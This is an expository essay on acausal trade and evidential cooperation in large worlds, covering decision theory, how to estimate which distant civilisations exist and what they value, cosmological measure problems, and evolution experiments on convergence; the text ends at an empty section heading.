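# Estimating which distant agents exist, by simulation and survey, for acausal trade

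## How agents who can never meet could trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect one another. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, so the parties may be people, civilisations or superintelligent machines, and they may live so far apart that no signal from one will ever reach the other. Each side gains because the other makes events a little more to its liking in a place it cannot reach.

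The idea comes from debates over the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other ("defecting"), whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People usually escape such dilemmas through reputation or the threat of retaliation. Agents who never interact have neither, so any reason to cooperate must come from what each can infer about how the other thinks. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combined an existing argument for cooperating with players who think alike with the hypothesis that the universe is very large, and concluded that we can cooperate with inhabitants of regions we will never observe.

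### The donation game

Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, described a one-off game he had offered by letter to twenty friends. Oesterheld restates it with simpler payoffs. Twenty participants receive the same letter and must answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) without consulting anyone. Each "C" gives every other participant $2, and each "D" gives $5 to the participant who sent it. Each participant plays once and cares only about her own bank balance. According to the letter, the participants all think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

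If k of the other nineteen cooperate, a cooperator receives 2k dollars and a defector receives 2k + 5, so defecting pays $5 more whatever k is. If everyone defects for that reason, each gets $5, but if everyone cooperates, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A lone defector among cooperators would get $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors would get nothing.

Under causal decision theory, the view that one should choose an action based on what it causes, a player should answer "D". Her answer doesn't affect what the other nineteen answer, and whatever they answer, she gets $5 more by defecting.

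Evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose by what an action is evidence for, can give the opposite answer. Let p be the probability that any given participant cooperates if this player does, and q the probability if she defects. Her expected payoff is 38p dollars if she cooperates and 38q + 5 if she defects, so she should cooperate when p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. If the other players are exact copies of her, deciding deterministically in identical circumstances, then p is 1 and q is 0, so she gets $38 by cooperating and $5 by defecting. Small differences between the players, such as a lost childhood memory or a letter in another font, should hardly weaken the correlation between their choices. Among people who have little in common, p − q may well fall below 0.13, and then an evidential player defects too.

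Hofstadter gave a different argument for cooperation. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, all good reasoners must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, then, and each player prefers that everyone cooperate. Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the principle that similar reasoners should choose as if choosing for all of them, taking into account that the others are doing the same.

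In the original version of the game, fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15, whereas each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he inferred that six or seven players would cooperate, and he defected on that basis. His forecast was excellent, but Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own mind to predict the others' choices and then treated his final choice as unconnected to theirs.

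### Choosing a policy before the news arrives

Information about the other players can remove the evidential case for cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, almost perfect at predicting replies, who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about the others' choices, so p and q are nearly equal and an evidential player defects. Every participant hears such a forecast and reasons the same way, so the forecasts come true.

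Updateless decision theory is the view that one should follow the policy that would have looked best before one's particular observations. In the plain donation game, it gives sufficiently similar players the same recommendation as evidential decision theory. In the postal worker's version, it still recommends "C", because before anyone spoke to the postal worker, the best policy for a group of similar players was to cooperate regardless of the forecast. A group that follows this policy is unlikely ever to receive the gloomy forecast.

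Such a policy can leave the person who follows it worse off. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless player still pays after seeing tails, even though she then loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

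### Why causal decision theorists still defect

Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself, though Soares and Fallenstein themselves consider this mistaken. There is a parallel debate over Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes, the causal answer, and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists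 in decision theory leaned especially towards taking both.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives a recent version of the causal case. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each either let the other have $1 million or take an extra $1,000 for themselves. Alice sees herself as typical of a population that includes Sue, but she doesn't know what fraction of it cooperates. Her own decision to cooperate is a sample of one from that population, so it raises her estimate of that fraction and of the probability that Sue cooperates. At these stakes, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point in that probability is enough for evidential decision theory to recommend cooperating. Alice's choice would be too weak as evidence to matter only if she already knew as much as she would from watching about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated.

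In the donation game, an evidential player who thinks of her fellow players in this way should stop cooperating after observing far fewer of them. Once she has seen n players split evenly between cooperating and defecting, her own choice changes her estimate of the probability that each remaining player will cooperate by 1/(n + 1). That change is 0.14 after six players, just above the 0.13 threshold for cooperating, and 0.11 after eight, just below it.

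Neal accepts that the evidence is real but denies that it is a reason to act. If people are paired at random from the population, those who cooperate end up with $1,000 less on average than those who defect. Cooperators do better only if people belong to groups with different rates of cooperation and are paired within their own group. Even then, Alice can't control which group she belongs to, and Neal attributes the feeling that she ought to cooperate to moral intuition. An evidential theorist would answer that Alice does not yet know which group she is in and would rather learn that it is the cooperative one. The two camps disagree about whether that preference should guide her choice, and no experiment can settle the dispute because it is about what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

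The causal position allows two exceptions. The first is for a causal decision theorist who knows that someone will copy her tonight and that she will play against the copies tomorrow. She has good causal reason to commit herself now to cooperating, because the copies will inherit her dispositions. Oesterheld points out that this does not help with distant civilisations, because nobody made them by copying her future self. The second exception involves simulation. Neal grants that if a predictor works by accurately simulating a player's thoughts, and the simulation is conscious, the player cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, since her choice may cause the predictor to fill it. Outside such cases, a strict causal decision theorist has no use for an estimate of which distant trading partners exist.

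### Why the size of the universe matters

The argument for superrationality rarely applies on Earth, because people usually know a good deal about those they deal with, and that knowledge has the same effect as the postal worker. Nobody knows that much about a civilisation beyond the observable universe. If such civilisations exist, some of their members presumably think about problems like the donation game much as we do.

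Leslie (1991) described a universe whose other half contains one's exact double. Someone who wants a bird killed there can throw a stone at the corresponding bird here, because the double will throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that, for getting something done, it is as good as causing it. Exact doubles are useless as trading partners, though, because they already want what we want, so the interesting cases are agents who reason like us but value different things.

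Our links with such agents may be weak, but many weak links can have a large combined effect. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents in the universe do not correlate with us on this question. If a billion others remain, and our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators. In the donation game with N other players, a cooperator needs p − q to exceed only 5/(2N), a threshold that falls as N grows.

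Oesterheld called the resulting proposal multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes it as a collective prisoner's dilemma among agents in causally disconnected places. In this model, an agent's choice to compromise is evidence that agents with other values will help it, but also that agents who share its values will divert effort to others' goals. The resulting gains and losses both grow with the size of the universe, so a large universe alone is not enough to make compromise worthwhile. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who do not. If so, the losses could outweigh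 the gains however many agents there are, and DiGiovanni thinks this probably holds for advanced superintelligences as well as for humans.

The premise of a large universe is better supported. In the simplest version, space is infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the most popular model. Eternal inflation, in which our universe is one of many, would also provide enough distant agents, as would the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Oesterheld also argues that someone who gives even odds to a large universe should mostly plan for one, because her decision matters far more if many others are making correlated decisions. This argument fails for an agent who cares about average welfare across everything that exists, who would have the most influence if the universe were small.

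### Caring about places one cannot reach

An agent's light cone is the region of space and time that can affect it or be affected by it. Potential partners in ECL live outside one another's light cones, so an agent does a distant partner a favour by changing its own region in a way the partner would approve of. This works only if the partner cares about what happens in that region. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who reason well about cooperation but care only about Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our physical laws, so we have nothing to offer them.

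Many other value systems do apply beyond the light cone. Someone who thinks suffering is bad usually thinks it bad wherever it happens, and people regret the suffering of the long dead, whom they cannot help. But people act less impartially. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, yet give rather little to charities that work far away. A trader therefore has to consider how much a counterpart still cares about what happens at a distance.

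Where such trade is still possible, the gains can be large because effort spent on a single goal has diminishing returns. For example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with almost none left. Further effort would add 1 unit to its own goal, while the same effort spent on art and science would add 100 units for agents elsewhere who value those things. An agent who values art may face the reverse situation, in a world that has plenty of art but also misery that would be easy to relieve. Both do much better by their own values if each works on what its own world lacks.

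### Similarity and prediction

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), my choice is evidence about yours because we decide in similar ways. Neither of us needs a detailed picture of the other, and the agent I help need not be the one who helps me. If A can benefit only B, B only C, and C only A, all three gain from a general habit of helping.

Acausal trade proper relies on prediction, and the parties may differ greatly in their goals and how they think. Each has a model of the other, perhaps from knowing its source code, and follows a policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. A party gains nothing by planning to back out at the last moment if the other is a good predictor, because the other's model of it will include that plan. Mutual prediction can lead to a regress, since A must predict B's prediction of A, which depends on A's prediction of B, and so on. Oesterheld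 cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues showing that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes avoid this regress and cooperate.

The line between superrationality and acausal trade is not sharp. Oesterheld regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge establishes the correlation directly, so they don't need to model each other. For evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent needs to know roughly what similar reasoners tend to value. For trade that relies on mutual modelling, it must also know whether a particular kind of counterpart can predict it and would base its decision to help on that prediction. Simulating the counterpart is one way to learn this.

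### Partners nobody has listed

The twenty players in the donation game never meet, but they learn nearly everything they need from a letter: how many other players there are, that all of them want money, what each can do for the others, and that they all think alike. An agent trading with others across the universe has to infer all of this, starting with whether the others exist.

A superintelligence might easily infer that other superintelligences probably exist, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal and agents elsewhere would tend to acquire it. But it could infer very little from this about what they want, because goals can be complex and arbitrary. The more exactly a trader describes a possible partner, the less likely that partner is to exist. One proposed response is to do small favours for many possible partners instead of looking for a single one. The share of effort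 given to each would depend on the probability that it exists, though how large that share should be is a separate question.

That proposal takes the probabilities as given. Buresh could use his own wavering to estimate how nineteen strangers would choose because he knew that they were all friends of Hofstadter's who had received the same letter. A civilisation that has never observed another can also use itself as a sample, but it doesn't know whether it is typical.

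## What has to be estimated

A civilisation can be typical in some respects and unusual in others, and only some of those respects matter to a trader. The sheer number of civilisations matters very little. In Treutlein's model, every agent belongs to a type, a class of agents with the same values and the same means of helping others. If there are many agents, an agent of type t can expect a utility of roughly

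(n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′. Here n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that one agent of type t′ provides to an agent of type t. Cut n from a trillion to a billion and every option loses the same fraction of its value, so the best option stays the best. Changing the proportions can change which option is best. (The formula fails if there are nearly as many types as agents, because what an agent does for itself then matters again.)

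A trader needs a probability distribution over types of agent, with enough detail about each type to predict what its members would do for others and want in return. Their values determine what counts as a favour to them, and their resources limit how large a favour they can do. Their decision procedure determines whether they see any reason to cooperate with agents they can't affect, and which rule they would use to divide the gains. Some agents who accept the reasoning may still not act on it, so the trader has to estimate their willingness to reciprocate separately. The trader also has to estimate what they believe about agents like us, because a counterpart that thinks our type is very rare expects little from us and so has little reason to accept a compromise that serves our values.

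Reciprocation is also a matter of degree. As in the donation game, the weaker the correlation between two agents' choices, the more a favour must benefit the recipient, relative to what the giver gives up, for cooperation to be worthwhile.

### Conditions for a useful partner

Many agents could exist but be useless as trading partners. Oesterheld's first requirement is that a partner care about states of the world and not only about its own conduct or state of mind. An agent that cares only about keeping its own promises gains nothing from events in another galaxy. This requirement probably excludes few agents altogether, though it rules out part of what most of them value as a basis for trade. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2014 survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44.1 per cent favoured ethical theories centred on duties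 or character. But 68.2 per cent of them all would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 7.6 per cent would not. People who refuse to kill usually also want others to commit fewer murders, and a distant agent can help with that. We can't infer the proportions elsewhere from a survey of one profession on one planet.

A partner must also care about what happens in distant regions. *Implications of ECL*, an essay on how this kind of cooperation should change people's priorities, focuses mainly on "universe-wide values", which would lead someone who could affect enough distant worlds to care mostly about the effects there. The essay suggests that most people hold such values alongside others. Attitudes also change with distance. Oesterheld points out that many people who support legalising cannabis would be uneasy if their own daughter smoked it. Only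 their attitude to distant strangers is relevant to acausal trade, so a civilisation that uses its everyday preferences to estimate what others want will be using the wrong preferences.

Others must be able to work out what the partner values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues that human values are fragile. Leaving out one small part, such as our dislike of boredom, might produce a universe that replays a single pleasant experience for ever. If other species' values are like this, acting on a rough guess at them may be worth almost nothing to those species. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates the problem, and adds that a trader doesn't need to please any particular species. A slightly wrong guess at one species' values would match another's if values fill a continuous region, but would please nobody if they form small clusters with empty space between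 them. Oesterheld leans towards the continuous view. Few people on Earth combine the moral views of the Bible with those of the Quran, but in a large enough universe there should be planets where the Bible commands fasting during Ramadan.

Others must also be able to do something for the partner. This rules out the Namuhs, who care only about a species that can't exist here, but it can also rule out very capable agents. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who value only new mathematical knowledge. They have probably already proved any theorem that we could.

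Even agents who can help each other may gain nothing by trading. Suppose a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. For each ton the queen makes into staples, she gives up a ton of paperclips and he gains a ton of staples, so an even trade leaves neither better off. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another and many goals are compatible.

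An agent need not be able to help *us*, at least for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where the agents we help can differ from those who help us. Oesterheld thinks we can safely exclude agents who never cooperate on superrational grounds, since cooperators lose nothing if others adopt the same rule. Excluding weak agents is riskier, because doing so is evidence that stronger agents will exclude us. If we rely on mutual prediction, we can be stricter and exclude agents that have no idea we might exist, because they can't make their help depend on ours.

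### A worked example

Suppose there are three types of civilisation, A, B and C. They differ in their values, how common they are, how many units of resources each civilisation has, and how many of them reciprocate.

| Type | Share of civilisations | Resources each | Share of all resources | Proportion that reciprocate | Share of reciprocators' resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 16% | 50% | 27% |
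| B | 30% | 4 | 32% | 50% | 55% |
| C | 10% | 20 | 53% | 10% | 18% |

In a group of 100 civilisations, 60 are type A, 30 are type B and 10 are type C. Type A is the most common, but type C has the most resources, with 200 units in total compared with 120 for B and 60 for A. However, only one of the ten C civilisations reciprocates, so C contributes 20 units to any trade, compared with 30 from A and 60 from B. Type B is second in both number and total resources, but it contributes the most to trade, which is the measure that best predicts how much help is available.

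The example also shows why estimating each feature separately is not enough. Of the 100 civilisations, 46 reciprocate. A trader who knew this figure, but not how it varied between types, would apply 46 per cent to all three and conclude that C had 53 per cent of the cooperating resources, nearly three times the true figure. The same holds in Treutlein's general model, where allowing for agents who don't cooperate is equivalent to changing the weights of the types. With a large population, this makes no difference to the comparison if every type has the same proportion of cooperators.

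A trader has to estimate how its counterparts will divide the gains from cooperation as well as which types they belong to, because how much help each type can give doesn't settle how much each should receive. The usual proposal is that all cooperators pursue a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their individual utility functions, but the weights can be chosen in several ways. Oesterheld thinks the gains should probably be in proportion to the resources that each value system puts in. A compromise that gives a beggar and a millionaire equal weight leaves the millionaire worse off, since she spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets little back. *Implications of ECL* tentatively suggests weighting each set of values by the number of people who hold it and are sympathetic to this kind of cooperation. If we count each civilisation in the example as one supporter, A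 gets 65 per cent of the weight, B 33 per cent and C 2 per cent.

### Which civilisations to count

These percentages depend on which population they describe. The narrowest choice is the set of civilisations in our own light cone. They would be the easiest to study, because we might one day observe or meet some of them. But we could also bargain with them directly, so acausal trade would be least useful with them.

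A wider population includes civilisations in our universe that are too far away ever to reach us. They live under the same physical laws, so what we learn about life and societies nearby should apply to many of them. An even wider population includes agents in other universes. These universes might be branches of a quantum multiverse that share our past, or regions with different physical constants and even a different number of dimensions.

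Ngo, in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, expects the best partners to be moderately distant from us. We could predict fairly well what humanity would be like if the Industrial Revolution had begun in China, and work out that it would want people to preserve Confucian teachings. But traditional Chinese values already have considerable influence in our world, and their supporters have probably secured the easiest gains. Civilisations that arose under very different physical laws might offer larger gains, but we could only guess vaguely at what they want.

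The population can also be too broad to be useful. Some philosophers hold that every possible world exists. Oesterheld notes that if they are right, everything that can happen happens somewhere whatever we do, so no action seems better than any other.

### Proportions in an infinite universe

If an infinite universe contains infinitely many civilisations of each of types A, B and C, it is unclear what it means for 60 per cent of civilisations to be type A. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) uses whole numbers to illustrate the difficulty. If we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the proportion of even numbers approaches a half. If we instead list two odd numbers for each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, the proportion approaches a third, even though the list still includes every whole number exactly once.

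A measure is a rule for how much each agent or region counts. If space is infinite but much the same everywhere, a natural measure comes from counting the civilisations of each kind in a sphere as the sphere grows. The proportions should settle to the same values wherever the sphere is centred.

Eternal inflation is harder to deal with. In this theory, space keeps expanding rapidly forever and producing new regions like ours, so everything that can happen happens infinitely often. We could count only what happens before some date and then move the date later and later, but *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (2012) explains that there is no unique way to define the same date across all these regions, and that the answer is extremely sensitive to the definition. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes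 it as the main new puzzle that the multiverse raises.

How we count civilisations matters to traders because rich civilisations may well be old ones. Suppose every region produces a young, poor civilisation that becomes old and rich a million years later, and the number of regions grows tenfold every million years. If we count region by region, there is one old civilisation for every young one. If we count every stage that civilisations have reached by a given date, young stages outnumber old ones by about ten to one, because most regions are too recent to have reached the second stage. Choosing a later date doesn't change this ratio.

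A measure also doesn't tell an observer what to infer from its own existence, which is the subject of the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

### Whether traders must agree on the weights

Ngo thinks that trade can work without a single correct measure, as long as different civilisations arrive at similar distributions. Ngo imagines a future humanity that controls many galaxies and uses "psychohistory", a science of how civilisations develop, to group other civilisations into clusters by their values and their ability and willingness to trade. Each cluster then needs a weight for "how real" its members are. Ngo says that a quantum multiverse comes with these weights, but that comparing different kinds of multiverse may require arbitrary choices.

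The quantum weights require an extra assumption. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) explains that, according to the physicist Lev Vaidman, the many-worlds interpretation needs at least one postulate about the relative sizes of worlds. His own postulate weights each world by the squared magnitude of its amplitude, the number that quantum theory assigns to it. Any civilisation that experiments with quantum systems will see outcomes occur with frequencies that match this rule. Civilisations in a quantum multiverse therefore have good reason to adopt the same weights, and Ngo needs only that agreement.

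Agreement about universes with different physical constants depends on unsettled physics. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) calculates probabilities from how common each set of constants is, how habitable it makes a universe, and an "induced weight" that depends on the underlying theories of cosmology and particle physics. Two civilisations with different fundamental theories could therefore disagree about the weights, though they might come to agree if each eventually found the correct theory.

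Eternal inflation is a more serious test, because knowing all the physics might still not determine the measure. Agreement is possible even without a uniquely correct answer. For example, almost everyone would list the whole numbers in the usual order, and mathematicians have used that order to define proportions for over a century without finding an inconsistency. But spacetime has no equally obvious order.

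Physicists differ on how much this matters. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) sets out two axioms that a measure should satisfy and shows that in a simple model of an infinite universe no measure satisfies both. In some more realistic cases, some measures do, but they appear unacceptable for other reasons. According to *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), however, most approaches to the problem lead to similar conclusions, and the difficulty is less severe if all regions end up in the same vacuum state. Both papers could be right, since several flawed measures may still give similar answers, which might be enough for a trader even if it would not satisfy a cosmologist.

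How similar the weights must be depends on the case. In the worked example, a trader would have to give type C three times as much weight for C's share of the cooperating resources to match B's. Two traders who differed by a factor of two would still both put B first. A tenfold difference, like the one between the two ways of counting old civilisations, would raise C's share from 18 to 69 per cent. Even small differences lose some of the possible gains. Treutlein shows that all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of utility functions to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The model also assumes that all agents start from the same prior probabilities for the types, and Treutlein is unsure how far cooperation would survive without this.

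Traders' estimates may not be so close. A commenter on Ngo's post objects that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and that agents who are not exact copies are very unlikely to use the same approximations and abstractions. The objection is about agents' decisions, but it applies equally to how they would sort civilisations into clusters. It is strongest against schemes that need exact agreement, whereas Ngo requires only similarity.

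Civilisations in different places also have different evidence. Oesterheld suggests that the inhabitants of a universe with very simple laws might find a single universe the simpler hypothesis and give the rest of us no weight. Each civilisation also has a motive to prefer a measure under which its own type is common. Oesterheld argues against choosing weights that favour one's own values, because doing so is evidence that others will do the same. The same argument applies to measures. If every civilisation picks the measure that suits it best, their weights will diverge.

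## What one planet's history can tell about other civilisations

We know of only one technological species, our own. Until we can observe others, any estimate of which types of civilisation exist has to start from what happened on Earth. Oesterheld proposes two ways of using that record. One is to study people who accept the case for superrational cooperation, or to study people in general and assume that cooperators resemble the rest of their civilisation. The other is to study the processes that produce values, chiefly biological and cultural evolution, and work out what values they would produce elsewhere.

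A good enough understanding of those processes could in principle let us work out the values of civilisations throughout the multiverse. Oesterheld expects accurate predictions to be very difficult, however, and suggests combining the two approaches by taking a value that humans hold and asking whether evolution systematically favours it. The value should be common elsewhere if evolution does favour it, and rare if it is an accident of our history. This method is risky because people can easily invent a story in which any human trait was bound to evolve. We would also have to think of values that no human has ever held.

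### What evolution suggests about others' values

Almost every agent elsewhere presumably either evolved or descends from agents that did, including any machines that evolved species built. Oesterheld leaves most of the detail to evolutionary psychology but expects other species' moral intuitions to be as untidy as ours. Those species may also share our habit of caring differently about near and distant things. According to psychology's construal level theory, people think about nearby things in detail and about distant things abstractly, in terms of their essential features. Any animal needs detailed thinking for daily life. Planning ahead, making specialised tools and living in large groups also require abstract thinking, so a species that builds a civilisation probably has both. This would help traders, because values that depend only on a situation's main features are easier to satisfy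 with a rough guess.

Psychologists have hardly studied how people feel about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld turns to research on the distant future. In 2013, Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legalising cannabis or limiting climate change. Only the expectation that the change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted support for it now. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered less or only in a few cases. If distant partners are similar, we might please them more by improving people's characters than by making people richer. Oesterheld treats this only as an illustration. The participants may have assumed that a caring society would also be a happy one, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim disagree about what makes a person moral.

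Cultural evolution, or how ideas and practices spread and change, matters because cooperators may differ culturally from the rest of their species. Oesterheld therefore asks what kind of person would accept superrationality. People with unusual values have more reason to care about cooperation. An odd idea with little everyday use will appeal mainly to curious, open-minded people. People who think of goals as utility functions will more easily see that agents in separate universes can have preferences about each other's worlds, so game theorists may be overrepresented. These guesses apply mainly to civilisations like ours.

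Too few people reason superrationally for a useful survey, so Oesterheld looks at groups that might resemble those who do. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, the strongest correlation with taking one box in Newcomb's problem was 0.15, for philosophers who saw their work as Wittgensteinian, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation. On LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, people who take one box outnumber those who take two by about ten to one. Its members are overwhelmingly liberal and care more about animals than most people in Western countries. But they have read many of the same essays and influenced one another, so their shared politics may have little to do with their decision theory.

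Oesterheld calls this "very weak evidence" about the compromise utility function. It reveals little about civilisations very different from ours, and even in similar ones, other groups might have taken up superrationality first. Early adopters may also differ from later ones. The typical computer user of 1970 had rare technical skills, whereas today almost anyone can use a computer. If superrationality spread, its later supporters would probably resemble ordinary people more closely.

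The agents that eventually trade may also differ from the species that evolved. Some civilisations may destroy themselves or choose not to settle other planets, and Oesterheld argues that their values should count for less. In others, scanned and simulated brains might outnumber biological people, or superintelligent machines might take over with values that differ from their makers'. In those cases, even a complete account of how evolved species acquire values would describe the predecessors of our trading partners rather than the partners themselves.

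### Whether evolution would repeat itself

Oesterheld's approach depends on how similar the results of evolution would be on another planet. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought they would be different. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined replaying the tape of life and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again even in a million replays. He attributed this to contingency, meaning that a historical result depends on "an unpredictable sequence of antecedent states" (quoted in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*), so a major change at any step would have altered it.

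Gould was unclear about what the replay would involve. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that he sometimes described starting again from identical conditions and sometimes changing a small detail at the start. The first version tests whether chance alone can change the outcome, and the second tests how much the outcome depends on earlier events. Neither quite matches a trader's problem, because life on another planet would have started from very different conditions.

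Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, holds nearly the opposite view. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he argues that evolution has surprisingly few workable options and that "something very like a human" was inevitable. His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs called theropods. Madagascar's poisonous frogs closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics, and a single-celled parasite of marine worms has evolved a body like a tapeworm's, with segments and attachment structures.

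Conway Morris also argues that the major steps towards complex animals were probable because much of what they required already existed. Sponges, for example, have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that other animals use where nerve cells meet. This makes it less surprising that nerves evolved on Earth, but life elsewhere would not have inherited the same proteins. His argument is stronger where the components evolved more than once, as he says the sodium channels used in nerve signalling did. He accepts that current evidence points to a single origin for mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, though he suspects that later evolution may have hidden other origins.

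A list of convergences also can't show how often evolution repeats itself, since it leaves out lineages that faced the same problem and did not converge. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses a long finger. Blount and colleagues say the overall frequency of convergence is difficult to measure.

### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

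Bacteria reproduce fast enough for biologists to run Gould's experiment on a small scale. In February 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single genotype. According to *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015), researchers move 1 per cent of each population every day into fresh liquid, where the supply of glucose limits growth. Every 75 days, or about 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

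The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population's fitness (how well it competes in these conditions) rose by about 70 per cent over 50,000 generations, and typical pairs of populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth. Beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the DNA.

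The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it and grew several times larger. The other eleven still hadn't evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

The ability to use citrate might have depended on a single extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. To find out, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again in thousands of replays. Citrate use appeared only in populations that started with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of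 the original ancestor. Some mutation by generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability much easier to evolve.

Competition also affected whether bacteria that could use citrate survived. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have slightly benefited the ancestor, but any early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful for a time, until further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By then, competition had eased enough for citrate users to survive and improve.

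*E. coli* can evolve the ability to use citrate much sooner under different conditions. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that when citrate was the only source of carbon, citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations, through the same general kind of mutation. How rare an outcome is therefore depends on the environment as well as on chance. For a trader, this means a trait that took a long time to evolve on Earth might appear quickly on a planet where survival depends on it.

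Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result was contingent but thinks it has "only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability from loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. Something that is rare in any one lineage can be almost certain to happen somewhere if there are enough lineages. If each population had a one-in-twelve chance of evolving citrate use, the chance that at least one of a hundred populations would do so is over 99.9 per cent. But even twelve controlled replays leave the chance for each population very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in twelve runs from 0.2 to 38 per cent, and at 0.2 per cent, a hundred populations would have only about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success.

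Other experiments start with populations that already have different histories. Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations and started three new populations from each. They let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The new populations differed greatly in fitness at first but soon became similarly fit.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species and found that populations are less likely to converge the longer they have evolved apart and the more their earlier environments differed. Species on different planets presumably have no common ancestor, so this trend favours Gould's view that evolutionary outcomes depend on history. But a dependence on history doesn't always make outcomes differ. If nearly every lineage goes through the necessary earlier step, nearly all can reach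 the same result. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports both patterns in starving bacteria.

Fitness tends to repeat more reliably than the genes and traits behind it. By analogy, a trader can be more confident that distant species are good at surviving than about what they want, except for values a species needs to survive or build a civilisation. Bacterial populations that do equally well on the food they evolved with often do unequally well on a different food. Similarly, two species might behave alike while resources are scarce but want very different things once they control a galaxy.

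### How far human societies repeat themselves

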